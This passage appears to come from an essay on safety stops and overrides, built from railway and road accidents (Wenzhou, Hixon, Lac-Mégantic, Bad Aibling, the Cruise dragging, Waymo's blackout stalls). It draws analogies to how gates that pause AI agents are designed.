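| 20:24 | D301 leaves Yongjia at normal speed |
| about 20:29 | D3115 moves again and reappears on the control centre's display |
| 20:30:05 | D301 hits D3115 from behind at 99 km/h |

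While D3115 stood still, its driver called the dispatcher six times, and the operator at Wenzhou South called the driver three times. None of the nine calls connected. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172, and carriages fell from a viaduct.

The dispatcher was working a 12-hour shift and handled eight other trains in the minutes before sending D301. According to Li and colleagues, the dispatcher checked the line by confirming the state of the equipment at both stations and asking about a train that had come through in the opposite direction. Neither check showed where D3115 was. The dispatcher also believed that the equipment was fail-safe, so a clear section on the display seemed good evidence that D3115 had left it. D301's driver received no warning about the faults.

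D3115 appeared on the display when it finally moved into the next section. The dispatchers saw the danger and tried to radio D301, but less than a minute remained before the collision. D301's driver had already lost most of the braking distance when D3115's tail lights came into view.

Zhengzhou Evening News estimated that D301 was running at about 180 km/h before it braked and that D3115 was moving at 20 km/h. If those estimates are right, and D301's brakes slowed it at 1 m/s², a warning that led it to brake about six seconds sooner could have prevented the collision.

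Detonators would not have given D301 enough room. A guard who set out as soon as D3115 stopped could have walked about 700 m in eight minutes. At 180 km/h, D301 needed about 1,250 m to stop, slightly more than the three-quarters of a mile in the 1898 rule.

The official report blamed the design of the control equipment, the authorities' safety procedures and the response to the failure, and held 54 people responsible. Han (2012) reports that the design institute had neither set up a formal team to develop the LKD2-T1 nor tested it thoroughly, and that the Ministry of Railways had allowed its installation anyway. Sun (2012), in *The important revelation of “7·23” passenger train accident*, drew lessons mainly about managing the development and approval of new railway products, but also called for better emergency response.

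### The failure and the forced stop

Both accidents involved a wrong-side failure, in which a section with a train in it showed as clear. If detection had worked, the following train would have waited and each stop would have been an ordinary delay. So neither collision is an argument against stopping a train that has lost its permission to move. Letting train 214 continue without speed commands could have sent it into train 110.

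But the forced stops made the failures much more dangerous. Even while braking, a train that entered the faulty section near Fort Totten at 55 mph would have been completely inside it, and therefore undetected, for only about six seconds. Trains had been crossing that section for five days without a collision, but train 214 stopped inside it and stayed there until train 112 hit it.

At Wenzhou, D3115 reached the next section less than a minute after it restarted. If nothing had held it, it would probably have reappeared on the display by about 20:22, two minutes before D301 left Yongjia.

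At Fort Totten, one faulty circuit caused both the stop and the failure to detect the stopped train. At Wenzhou, damage from one storm caused both. Stopping is a sensible rule for a train that loses information, but it protects that train from others only if they still have the information, and a fault that cuts off one train may also cut off the rest.

A local stop is therefore safe only if everything that depends on the stopped party learns about it in time, through a channel that the original fault has not broken. Track circuits and radio can be two such channels. At Wenzhou both failed on the same night, and the people at each end knew their calls had not got through. The dispatcher could have held D301 at Yongjia until someone had heard from D3115 or seen it arrive.

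The same problem can arise when a gate stops one AI agent and another agent depends on its work. Suppose the first agent is updating a price list and the gate blocks it halfway. Overnight, a second agent sends invoices from that list, some at old prices and some at new ones. An error message to the first agent would not prevent this. The second agent should have to find a mark that the update is complete before it sends anything. A missing mark would then hold the invoices back, much as silence after a detonator held a train back.

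Treating every loss of train detection as a danger can create a lot of work when the equipment is unreliable. WMATA could have kept every vanished Metrorail train on record and held the trains behind it until someone confirmed where it was. But with more than 1,000 ghost trains a week, staff would have had to investigate over 140 a day, nearly all of them false. Before adopting this rule, WMATA would have needed to repair its worst track circuits, the roughly 100 of 3,000 that produced most of the false alarms.

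## A lorry too slow for the crossing: Hixon, 1968

At a level crossing, a road vehicle may still be on the track when a train approaches. At most older British crossings, the gates were interlocked with the signals. A keeper closed the gates across the road and only then cleared the signals, while the train was still far enough away to stop. This kept the road closed for at least three or four minutes for each passenger train, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968).

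British Railways began installing automatic half-barrier crossings in 1961, which cut the closure to about 35 seconds for a fast train. The closure was short because the crossings were not connected to the signals. An approaching train started a fixed sequence when its wheels pressed a treadle, a switch beside the rail. Lights flashed and bells rang for eight seconds, the barriers took another eight to come down, and the fastest train allowed on the line arrived eight seconds after that. The barriers blocked only the entry lanes, so that a vehicle already on the track could drive off through the exit lanes.

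At Hixon, in Staffordshire, trains triggered the crossing's flashing lights at treadles 1,000 yards away. A train at the line's maximum of 85 mph covered that distance in 24 seconds. A 400-ton train needed 1,520 yards to stop from that speed, so a fast train could not stop before the road once it had triggered the lights.

The designers accepted this because they feared that a longer wait would tempt drivers to weave round the barriers through the open lanes, which the inquiry called zig-zagging. The design therefore made road users responsible for keeping out of the train's way.

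### 61 seconds needed, 24 allowed

On 6 January 1968 the haulage firm Robert Wynn and Sons was moving a 120-ton transformer to a depot just beyond the crossing. The transporter, a 32-wheel trailer with a tractor at each end, was 148 feet (45 m) long, and two police constables drove ahead of it in a car. When the transporter reached the crossing, the barriers were up and the lights were off. The load was three inches taller than the headroom posted for the overhead wires, so the leading driver, Groves, slowed to about 2 mph while the crew checked the gap by eye.

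To get clear, the back of the transporter had to pass the furthest rail, 30 feet beyond the first barrier:

| | |
|---|---|
| Distance to travel | 148 + 30 = 178 feet |
| Speed | 2 mph, or 2.93 feet per second |
| Time needed | 178 ÷ 2.93 ≈ 61 seconds |
| Warning before the fastest train | 24 seconds |

Even at 3 mph, Groves's usual speed over level crossings, the lorry would have needed 40 seconds to clear the crossing. By this calculation, it could have cleared the crossing in 24 seconds at about 5 mph, although the inquiry put the minimum speed at more than 6 mph.

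A train at full speed would hit the transporter if it reached the treadles in the first 37 seconds of the movement. About 26 trains a day used the line, so if they came at even intervals, the chance of this on any one trip was about 1 in 90. Six other very heavy loads had used the crossing in the previous two months without trouble. Even if all six had been as long and slow as this one, they would probably all have got across.

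This time an express from Manchester to London reached the treadles while the transporter was across both tracks. At about 75 mph, the train was about 27 seconds from the crossing. A barrier came down on the transformer. Groves saw the train and accelerated, and so did Illsley, the driver of the rear tractor, although this took Illsley into the train's path.

In *Safety last*, Palmer and Stuart (1968) estimated that the train driver would have needed a warning a mile before the crossing. A bend hid the crossing until the train was 300 yards from it, or 400 by the inquiry's estimate. The train hit the last seven or eight feet of the transformer. Three railwaymen in the locomotive and eight passengers died, and 45 people were injured. The transporter's crew of five escaped unhurt. The inquiry thought that a collision nearer the middle of the transformer might have killed many more people, so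 the transporter's two drivers were probably right to keep going.

### The telephone beside the barrier

A telephone on the barrier post linked the crossing to the nearest signal box. The notice beside it read "IN EMERGENCY or before crossing with exceptional or heavy loads or cattle PHONE SIGNALMAN". Signallers had instructions to ask the caller how long the vehicle needed to cross. They could not give permission if they had already let a train proceed towards the crossing. The caller had to ring again from the far side. If no second call came, the signaller had to stop the next train on each line and warn its driver of a possible obstruction.

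The inquiry concluded that a call would have prevented the collision. Groves did not make one, and said he had not noticed the sign. He told the inquiry he had assumed "there must be something in the mechanism" to stop trains while the load was on the crossing. Most of the gated crossings he was used to did work that way. The police escort did not know about the 24 seconds or the telephone either.

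The notice was poorly designed for drivers like Groves. It stood at an angle to the road, and the larger words at each end made it look like advice for emergencies only. But the inquiry did not think a better position would have changed the outcome, because Groves saw no danger and would probably have ignored the notice. The local signallers said nobody had ever rung them about a heavy load.

Robert Wynn and Sons had received a clearer warning than anyone. In November 1966 one of its lorries grounded on the automatic crossing at Leominster with an express approaching. The signaller could not stop the train, and the driver freed the lorry just in time. The firm wrote to British Railways that trains seemed to arrive within seconds of the lights starting. British Railways blamed the firm for the incident in its reply and did not mention the telephone. The directors were annoyed by the tone of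 the reply, let the matter drop and gave their drivers no warning. The inquiry called this the principal factor contributing to the disaster.

It also criticised how officials had chosen the 24 seconds. They had considered how long a car approaching at 60 mph needed to stop, added the time for the barriers to fall, and kept the last interval as short as they could. They never worked out how long the slowest vehicle needed to get off the crossing. Dutton's release timers, by contrast, allowed for the slow trains that needed the longest wait.

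The transport minister, Richard Marsh, told MPs that the inquiry had found that the immediate cause was Groves's failure to telephone, and he accepted the ministry's share of the responsibility (Hansard, 1968). But the inquiry also described Groves and the constables as mainly victims of shortcomings at more responsible levels. Its account supports that view, since the people who knew the timing had never told them.

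### A longer warning, and a call for slow vehicles

The ministry soon required drivers of specially authorised loads to telephone before using an automatic crossing. The inquiry recommended the same rule for every vehicle that could not cross at 10 mph or more. At that speed, even Wynn's transporter would have cleared the crossing in about 12 seconds.

It also recommended extending the warning from 24 seconds to 32, with all the extra time added after the barriers were down. The longer warning would be just enough for a 55-foot lorry in first gear, which needed 30 seconds. It would not be enough for the transporter at 2 mph, so very slow vehicles would still depend on the telephone call.

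Another change followed a collision at Beckingham in April 1968, while the inquiry was still sitting. A goods train passed, the barriers rose, and a waiting car started across. The lights began flashing again at once, because an express had reached the treadles just after the goods train cleared the crossing. The car stalled, and the express killed everyone in it. This sequence could leave as little as 18 seconds between the second warning and the arrival of the second train.

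The inquiry wanted the barriers to stay down if another train was within 20 seconds of the treadles. If they did rise, drivers would have at least 14 seconds before the next warning began, and then the full warning time. Hansard (1968) records that engineers had made this change at 23 crossings by 13 November, and that the minister expected more than half to have it by mid-1969.

The ministry worried that longer waits would lead more drivers to zig-zag round the half-barriers, which had caused five of the eight collisions at British automatic crossings since 1964. The inquiry thought this fear exaggerated, but a disaster at Kecskemét, Hungary, in 1973 suggests it had some basis. Most trains there stopped at a station just before the crossing, so drivers were used to waiting about 90 seconds and often zig-zagged. One day a train that didn't stop at the station reached the crossing after about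 30 seconds and hit a bus, killing at least 37 people.

### Closing the exits too

Barriers across the exit lanes make zig-zagging much harder, but they can also trap a vehicle on the track. French railways therefore lowered the exit barriers several seconds after the entry barriers. Even so, drivers trying to dodge through got trapped on two occasions in two years. The inquiry also worried that a nervous driver might stall on seeing a barrier come down ahead.

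A detector could keep the exit barriers up while a vehicle was between them. The inquiry judged the most promising detector to be wire loops under the road, which can distinguish a stationary or very slow vehicle from normal traffic. It considered using the loops to control the railway's signals, but they could also control a barrier.

Entry and exit barriers also need different safe states. The half-barriers at Hixon fell under their own weight if the power failed, which kept traffic off the track. Exit barriers that fell could trap a vehicle on the crossing, so they should stay up, even though drivers could then zig-zag around the lowered entry barriers.

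Neither a delayed exit barrier nor one that waits for vehicles can protect a lorry that has broken down on the track, because the train still comes. Full protection requires the signals to stay at danger until a detector has shown that the crossing is empty, and barriers on all the lanes to keep it empty afterwards. The check has to finish while the train is still more than a mile away, so the road closes much earlier. The inquiry compared closure times for a single train, from the fastest at 85 mph to the slowest at 30 mph:

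| Design | Road closed (seconds) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half-barriers, 24-second warning | 35 to 101 | The train hits a slow or stalled vehicle, or a driver zig-zags |
| Half-barriers, 32-second warning | 43 to 124 | The same, but fewer slow vehicles are caught |
| Half-barriers, with a detector that can turn signals to danger | 43 to 124 | A vehicle stalls too late for the train to stop, which means in the last 51 seconds at 85 mph |
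| Entry barriers, then exit barriers | 51 to 132 | The train hits a stalled or trapped vehicle |
| Entry and exit barriers, with signals held until the crossing is proved empty | 92 to 245 | The detector, barriers or signals fail, or one trapped vehicle stops several trains |

The inquiry rejected full protection, which would have raised the cost of a crossing from an average of at least £7,850 to about £30,000 and closed the road for about as long as the old gates did. Granville Berry, one of the inquiry's two expert assessors, disagreed and wanted railways to adopt full protection as soon as a reliable detector had been proved, and to keep existing interlocked gates until then.

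Accident figures could not settle this disagreement. Between 1961 and 1967, manned crossings had about one death a year for every 400 crossings. Automatic crossings had almost exactly the same rate from 1964 to 1967, but that rate was based on a single death, and the Hixon collision then killed 11 people. Most of the automatic crossings were also on quiet roads.

After a fatal accident at Halkirk, in Scotland, RAIB (2011) confirmed that automatic crossings with lights but no barriers were the riskiest type for drivers on public roads. So the case for leaving a crossing's exits open does not extend to its entrances. Barriers can also fail to protect the road at all. RAIB's *Train passed over Lydney level crossing with crossing barriers raised* (2011) records such an incident in March that year.

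### Before entering, and once inside

Half-barriers stop new vehicles entering the crossing but leave those already on it a way out. Similarly, a gate on an AI agent can refuse new work while still allowing the agent to finish or close down what it has already begun. A gate that refuses everything at once leaves the agent stuck partway through its work, much as a barrier across the exit would trap a vehicle on the crossing.

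The crossing's exit was open, but Wynn's transporter could not reach it in time. Before it entered, somebody needed to compare the 61 seconds it would take to cross with the 24 seconds of warning. The same check is needed when an agent must take a shop's website offline for 50 minutes to update it, using a login that expires after 20. If the gate compares the two times first, it can refuse the task while the website is still running, or arrange a longer login. Otherwise the login expires before the update is finished and the website stays offline. The gate should use the longest time the update could reasonably take, because the ministry's mistake at Hixon was to plan for typical traffic.

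Even a careful estimate of whether a vehicle will clear a crossing can be wrong. On 25 January 1968, less than three weeks after Hixon, a lorry carrying 30 tons of steel was crossing the line at Leominster at 5 mph, fast enough to clear in time. The jolting disconnected an air hose, and the trailer's fail-safe brakes locked automatically, as designed, leaving the lorry standing on the railway. An approaching train then set off the lights, and the lorry driver ran up the track towards it with a torch. The train happened to be a slow goods train climbing a gradient, and its driver managed to stop.

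## After the stop: Lac-Mégantic and Bad Aibling

The lorry at Leominster stayed where its brakes had stopped it, but in July 2013 an oil train parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, rolled away after its brakes had held it for about two hours.

According to *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), a driver working alone stopped the train for the night at about 22:50 on 5 July, on the main line at Nantes, 7.2 miles from Lac-Mégantic. It had five locomotives, a caboose, a box car and 72 tank cars carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. It weighed about 10,290 tons and stood on a gradient of 0.92%, so gravity pulled it downhill with a force of about 95 tons.

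Two kinds of brake held the train. The driver tightened the hand brakes, which are mechanical and need no power, on the locomotives, the caboose and the box car, but not on any tank car. The driver also left the locomotives' own air brakes on. These leak, so a compressor has to keep topping them up. Each compressor runs only while its locomotive is running, and the driver shut down four locomotives and left the first one running.

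The driver had told a controller that that locomotive was smoking, and they agreed to deal with it in the morning. At 23:40 someone reported a fire. Firefighters put it out by cutting off the fuel, then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both actions followed railway instructions, but they stopped the only working compressor.

| Time | Pressure in the locomotives' brakes (psi) | Event |
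|---|---|---|
| 23:58 | 69 | The first locomotive shuts down |
| 00:13 | 69 | Pressure starts to fall by about 1 psi a minute |
| 00:58 | 27 | The train starts to roll |
| 01:15 | 14 | The train derails in the town centre at 65 mph |

Sixty-three tank cars derailed and released about 6 million litres of oil. The fires and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

The locomotives had broken away and come to rest on an uphill slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, with no air left in their brakes, the front locomotives rolled back towards the town while people were still evacuating it. They hit the other locomotives and stopped. Railway officials then tightened the hand brakes.

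### A brake that came on only for a fast leak

The train also had automatic brakes on every car, of the kind Hutchinson wanted after Armagh. These come on when the air pipe parts, but a slow leak may not trigger them. Each car's valve responds to a difference between the pressure in the pipe and the pressure in the car's own reservoir. The driver had released these brakes at 23:03, and the pipe then lost air too slowly to apply them again. The TSB confirmed this with a similar train and also found that switching off the breakers did not apply the brakes.

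Neither the firefighters nor the railway's representative at the scene seems to have realised that the train needed a running engine to stay in place. The company, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway, had sent a track foreman after failing to find someone with locomotive experience. The firefighters and the foreman spoke by telephone to the controller in Farnham, a qualified driver who had parked trains at Nantes. The train's driver had told the controller that the train was secured, which was true only while the engine ran.

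Predicting how long the train would hold without the engine running would have been hard. The TSB reports that air brakes leak off at very different rates on different locomotives. In its test of a similar train, the pressure took 95 minutes to fall to 27 psi, while the locomotives from the accident took 66 minutes in a later test. The leakage was within industry norms.

### The test that could have shown the danger

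Company rules barred crews from relying on air brakes to hold a parked train. Crews had to release all the air brakes and check that the hand brakes alone held the train. The driver did this test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so it showed only that the two kinds of brake together held the train.

The company required at least nine hand brakes on a train of this length, and the driver had applied seven. One of the seven may have had no effect, because a worn and improperly repaired valve on the second locomotive failed when the TSB tested it. When the TSB timed a crew shutting down four locomotives and applying hand brakes, the job took 9 minutes 20 seconds with seven hand brakes, 95 seconds longer with nine, and eight minutes longer with 18.

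Nine hand brakes would probably have been too few. Canadian National required them on 40% of a train's cars on mountain lines with gradients of up to 1.4%, which would have meant about 30 on this train. A proper test would have mattered more than any of these numbers, because the rule was to keep adding hand brakes until the train passed it.

A siding beside the main line had a derail, a device that sits on the rail and throws runaway vehicles off the track before they reach the main line. The derail did not depend on air pressure in the brakes or on anyone calculating how many handbrakes to set. The siding was long enough for the train, but the railway was using it to store other cars.

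On 23 July 2013, Transport Canada issued an emergency directive that banned railways from leaving trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main line and required at least two crew members on such trains. These rules made it more likely that someone who understood the brakes would be there if an engine stopped. Railway Age's *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster* noted in August 2014 that regulations still did not require the kind of physical restraint that would have prevented the runaway. That October, Transport Canada set standard minimum numbers of hand brakes for parked trains and required an additional physical safeguard.

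A paused AI agent can likewise need to stay running. A lock that stops other programs from changing half-moved customer records often expires unless the program that took it keeps renewing it. If an operator shuts the agent down as an extra precaution, the renewals stop, and an hour later other programs can change the records. The gate should take over the lock before anyone shuts the agent down.

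### A correct refusal that looked like a fault

Even a stop that holds must eventually end, and ending it also requires rules. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when a stopped system may resume. Railways have detailed rules for moving trains past signals that will not clear. A signaller in Bavaria broke several of them on 9 February 2016.

A single track connects Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, and one signaller at Bad Aibling controlled both stations. An eastbound and a westbound train were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor. Germany's rail accident investigator, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung (BEU), reconstructed what happened in *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018). The signaller cleared the signal for the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor far too early, then apparently forgot doing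 so.

When the signaller tried to clear the signal for the eastbound train, the interlocking kept it at danger because the single track was already set for a train coming the other way. The signaller thought this was a fault and used the substitute signal, an extra light that lets a driver pass a main signal at danger. A second signal further along also stayed at danger, and the signaller overrode it in the same way.

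| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:40:47 | The westbound train stops at Kolbermoor, with its exit signal already at proceed |
| 06:43:38 | The eastbound train leaves Bad Aibling on the substitute signal |
| 06:45:02 | The westbound train leaves Kolbermoor on time |
| 06:45:41 | The eastbound train leaves an intermediate stop and continues past the second signal |
| 06:46:20 | The signaller sends an emergency call |
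| about 06:47 | The trains meet head-on |

The collision killed eleven people, and a twelfth died two months later. About 90 people were injured.

The signaller noticed the mistake about 40 seconds before the collision but pressed the wrong one of two emergency buttons, which called track workers and neighbouring signallers instead of the trains. These trains could stop from 100 km/h in about 300 m, and the BEU concluded that a call to the drivers could have prevented the collision. In training, signallers had practised the call to trains in calm conditions but had only discussed the other call. The BEU recommended combining the two calls under one button.

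The console did little to correct the signaller's belief. It lit the track to the other neighbouring station yellow when a train had permission to run on it, but the track between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor stayed dark. A light indicated that this line was reserved, without showing the direction. A 1984 order called for direction indicators on lines like this one, but existing installations had to get them only as funds allowed, and this one never did.

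The signaller also tried to release the supposed fault by pressing an auxiliary button together with the button for the eastbound signal on the single track, but this had no effect. Pressing it with the westbound signal's button instead would have set the signal at Kolbermoor to danger.

People who approve an AI agent's actions could make a similar mistake. Suppose a gate refuses a payment because another agent has already paid the invoice. If the gate displays only "refused", a reviewer may assume it is faulty and approve the payment. The gate should display the earlier payment.

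### An override with no check for an oncoming train

Railways need a way to get trains past a signal that will not clear, because otherwise one failed lamp or track circuit could strand every train behind it. German railways had substitute signals for this purpose by the 1920s. From 1943 the standard design let signallers use them independently of the interlocking's checks, and in 1948 the authorities approved them widely at station exits to speed up traffic.

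At Bad Aibling, the substitute signal at the station exit worked only after the signaller had locked the points against further movement, and the one further along worked only when a train was in the section before it. Neither was blocked when a train had permission to come the other way, although the interlocking already had this information and was holding the main signals at danger because of it.

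That check was left to the signaller, who had to establish that the previous train had left the section. But the rules were written mainly for trains following one another, and referred to the train that had last used the section. The dangerous train had permission to enter but had not yet set out. The signaller replaced the required check with a test of the track lights on the console. This test was not allowed while the line was reserved, and it lit only part of one section. The signaller was also waiting for the westbound driver to call from Kolbermoor, as drivers customarily did when trains passed there. The driver was not required to call and had no reason to do so with a proceed signal ahead.

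According to the BEU, only Germany and Austria let signallers use a substitute signal freely without requiring the train to run on sight or at a much lower speed. The BEU suggested adding such a requirement, or blocking the substitute signal when a train has permission to leave from the other end.

The second change, blocking the override, would have done more at Bad Aibling because it would have kept the eastbound train in the station. A speed limit on that train would have made the collision less severe and allowed more time for a warning, but the westbound train would still have been running at normal speed on a proceed signal. But the record of the opposing permission could itself be faulty, and then the override would fail when staff needed it. They would then have to give the driver a written or spoken order, which German rules also allow. This is slower, but it would rarely be needed.

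### Whether false refusals teach people to override

One possible explanation for an accident like this is that the equipment had often blocked safe movements, so staff had learned to treat every blocked movement as a fault. The BEU tested this at Bad Aibling by checking the counter that records each use of a substitute signal. Between 12 November 2015 and the collision, signallers there had used one twelve times, including twice for the eastbound train that morning. Only two of the other ten uses were on the line to Kolbermoor, both because of a broken-down train. All ten had a plausible explanation, and the fault log showed no unusual pattern. The BEU concluded that staff had been using the signal as intended.

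This evidence makes habit an unlikely explanation for Bad Aibling, but it covers only one signal box over three months. It cannot show whether frequent false refusals lead staff elsewhere to override correct ones. Testing that would require comparing how often staff override correct refusals in signal boxes with many faults and in those with few. The false alarms on Washington's Metrorail are related evidence, but they concern ignored alarms rather than overridden refusals.

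Other evidence from Germany suggests that signallers get too little practice. Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, who analysed the signaller's actions for the BEU, recommended realistic training partly because technical faults are rare. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, observes that almost all recent accidents caused by German signallers' errors had happened at small, quiet locations, where boredom makes attention drift. Pachl considers frequent faults a problem mainly because they delay trains, which creates pressure to relax the precautions for working without signals.

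The signaller at Bad Aibling had been playing a game on a phone for about 22 of the 31 minutes before 06:40:47. Stol.it reported that prosecutors initially called the accident a terrible failure by one individual. In December 2016 a court in Traunstein sentenced the signaller to three and a half years for negligent homicide. Pachl accepts that the game was a distraction but argues that the trial focused too narrowly on it and paid little attention to why every other safeguard had failed. The game had ended before the signaller used either substitute signal, and the BEU could not determine whether the signaller would have made the first mistake without the game.

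Pachl argues that the signaller's decisive error was to assume a fault without ruling out other reasons for the refusal. Signallers made the same kind of error in two other German cases in 2017, a collision near Meerbusch and a dangerous incident at Gruiten. German rules explained what to do once a signaller had identified a fault, but not how to identify one. A critic in the magazine Bahn-Report thought no rule was necessary, because any sensible person would ask why a signal had not cleared. Pachl replies that signallers do ask, but often struggle to find the right answer.

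Swiss rules already required the signaller, when a signal does not clear, to assume first that someone has missed an operation or that another movement is keeping it from clearing. The signaller may treat it as a fault only after ruling these out. The German network operator, DB Netz, adopted the rule word for word in the summer of 2018.

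## Driverless cars whose fallback is to stop

When railway signalling works, it keeps other trains away from a stopped train, but a driverless car that stops has no such protection. It stands on a road that other drivers, pedestrians and ambulances are using, and its software usually has to choose where to stop.

### The minimal risk manoeuvre

Engineers call this fallback a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard ISO 23793-1, defines it as the way an automated driving system reaches a minimal risk condition. This is a "stable, stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The system starts the manoeuvre if, for example, a component fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. In cars that rely on a human standby, the system also starts it if that person does not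 take over when asked.

Under the standard, the car should make the safest stop it can, which is often not the quickest. The car may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for example by stopping in its lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself.

The simplest type is a straight stop, where the car brakes while holding a straight course. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane, which matters on a bend. A road shoulder stop is more demanding because the car has to leave its lane and find room at the edge of the road. The choice depends on the state of the car and the traffic around it. A car whose steering has failed may be able to manage only a straight stop, while one with working steering and sensors might cross a lane to reach the shoulder. The type can also change partway through. ISO does not specify how a system should decide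 to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers.

The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The condition has to be a stable stop but need not be the least risky option available. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. Smith argues that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, regulators should arguably class it among cars that still need a human standby.

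The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collected data on immobilised cars from six operators of driverless cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) concludes that the risk depends heavily on where the car has stopped, and notes that none of the stoppages it reviewed had caused a crash or an injury. Hard braking by cars from one of those operators, Cruise, had contributed to ten crashes. These findings support ISO's preference for a gentle stop, but a count of crashes and injuries would not include delays to an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car.

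### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but one twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph and stopped for the final time 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived with serious injuries.

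Koopman assembled these timings from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives the same distance and a top speed of 7 mph.

Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put based on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise, Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in the car's map also contributed. The software was trying to reach the outermost lane, but the car was already in it.

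The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the impact, then lost track of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person. Washington's Metrorail software had similarly deleted trains from the screen when the track circuits stopped detecting them. In both systems, a lost detection did not reliably mean that the person or train had gone.

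The car stopped short of its intended place only because the woman's body caused a wheel to slip. The software treated the slip as a fault in the car's movement and slowed the car to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Cruise at first defended the manoeuvre as "achieving a minimal risk condition" (Route Fifty, *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount*, 2023). The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and partly because Cruise had not told officials about it at a meeting the day after the collision.

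### Whether to move after a collision

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the car would have stayed still on 2 October if its collision detection software had been updated. Cruise later closed down, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that none of Cruise's driverless systems remained on public roads.

Koopman proposes a stricter rule: after a collision, a car would not move until it was clear where every nearby pedestrian was, including anyone underneath. This would keep the car still even if its software still misclassified the collision, a case in which Cruise's update might let it move. Koopman also thinks the car should have waited for remote staff, who connected to its cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. If it had stood still for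 about three seconds longer, someone would have been watching before it moved, although they would have needed a little more time to work out what had happened.

Staying still would have left the woman under the car in a live traffic lane. But when emergency workers arrived about eight minutes after the collision, they asked the remote staff not to move the car while they freed her.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to pull over so readily because it had been criticized when they stopped and blocked streets. The commissioned reports do not establish this. However, a long line of stationary Cruise cars had blocked streets in North Beach that August, and city officials had complained repeatedly about driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

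### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

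The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and from the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
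| about 17:00 | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise well above normal |
| 17:28 | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car blocking the way to a fire |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car near the fire |
| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or recall them |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

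The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo cars also blocked city buses or trams in at least seven places, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to report everything.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, so up to 64 needed someone to collect the car. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as heavy traffic, and San Francisco acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. The ambulance and the blocked fire crews are therefore better evidence of harm than the total number of stops.

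Under the ISO standard, a temporary stop during normal driving is not a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car waiting for an answer at a dark junction seems to be making such a stop, so the standard's definition would not make it look for a better place to wait. This is reasonable if the answer comes in a few seconds, but a car that waits many minutes is effectively parked at the junction.

### When the whole fleet asks for help

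An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car makes one request per 80 minutes of driving, so the fleet makes 10 a minute and staff can answer them promptly. During a power cut, each car makes one per 20 minutes of driving, so the fleet at first makes 40 a minute, twice what the staff can handle.

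After ten minutes, about 160 cars are waiting. The queue keeps growing until 400 cars, half the fleet, are stopped. The other 400 then make 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer, and each stopped car waits about 20 minutes for help. The staff work as fast as before, and each car follows a cautious rule that would cause little trouble if only a few cars needed help.

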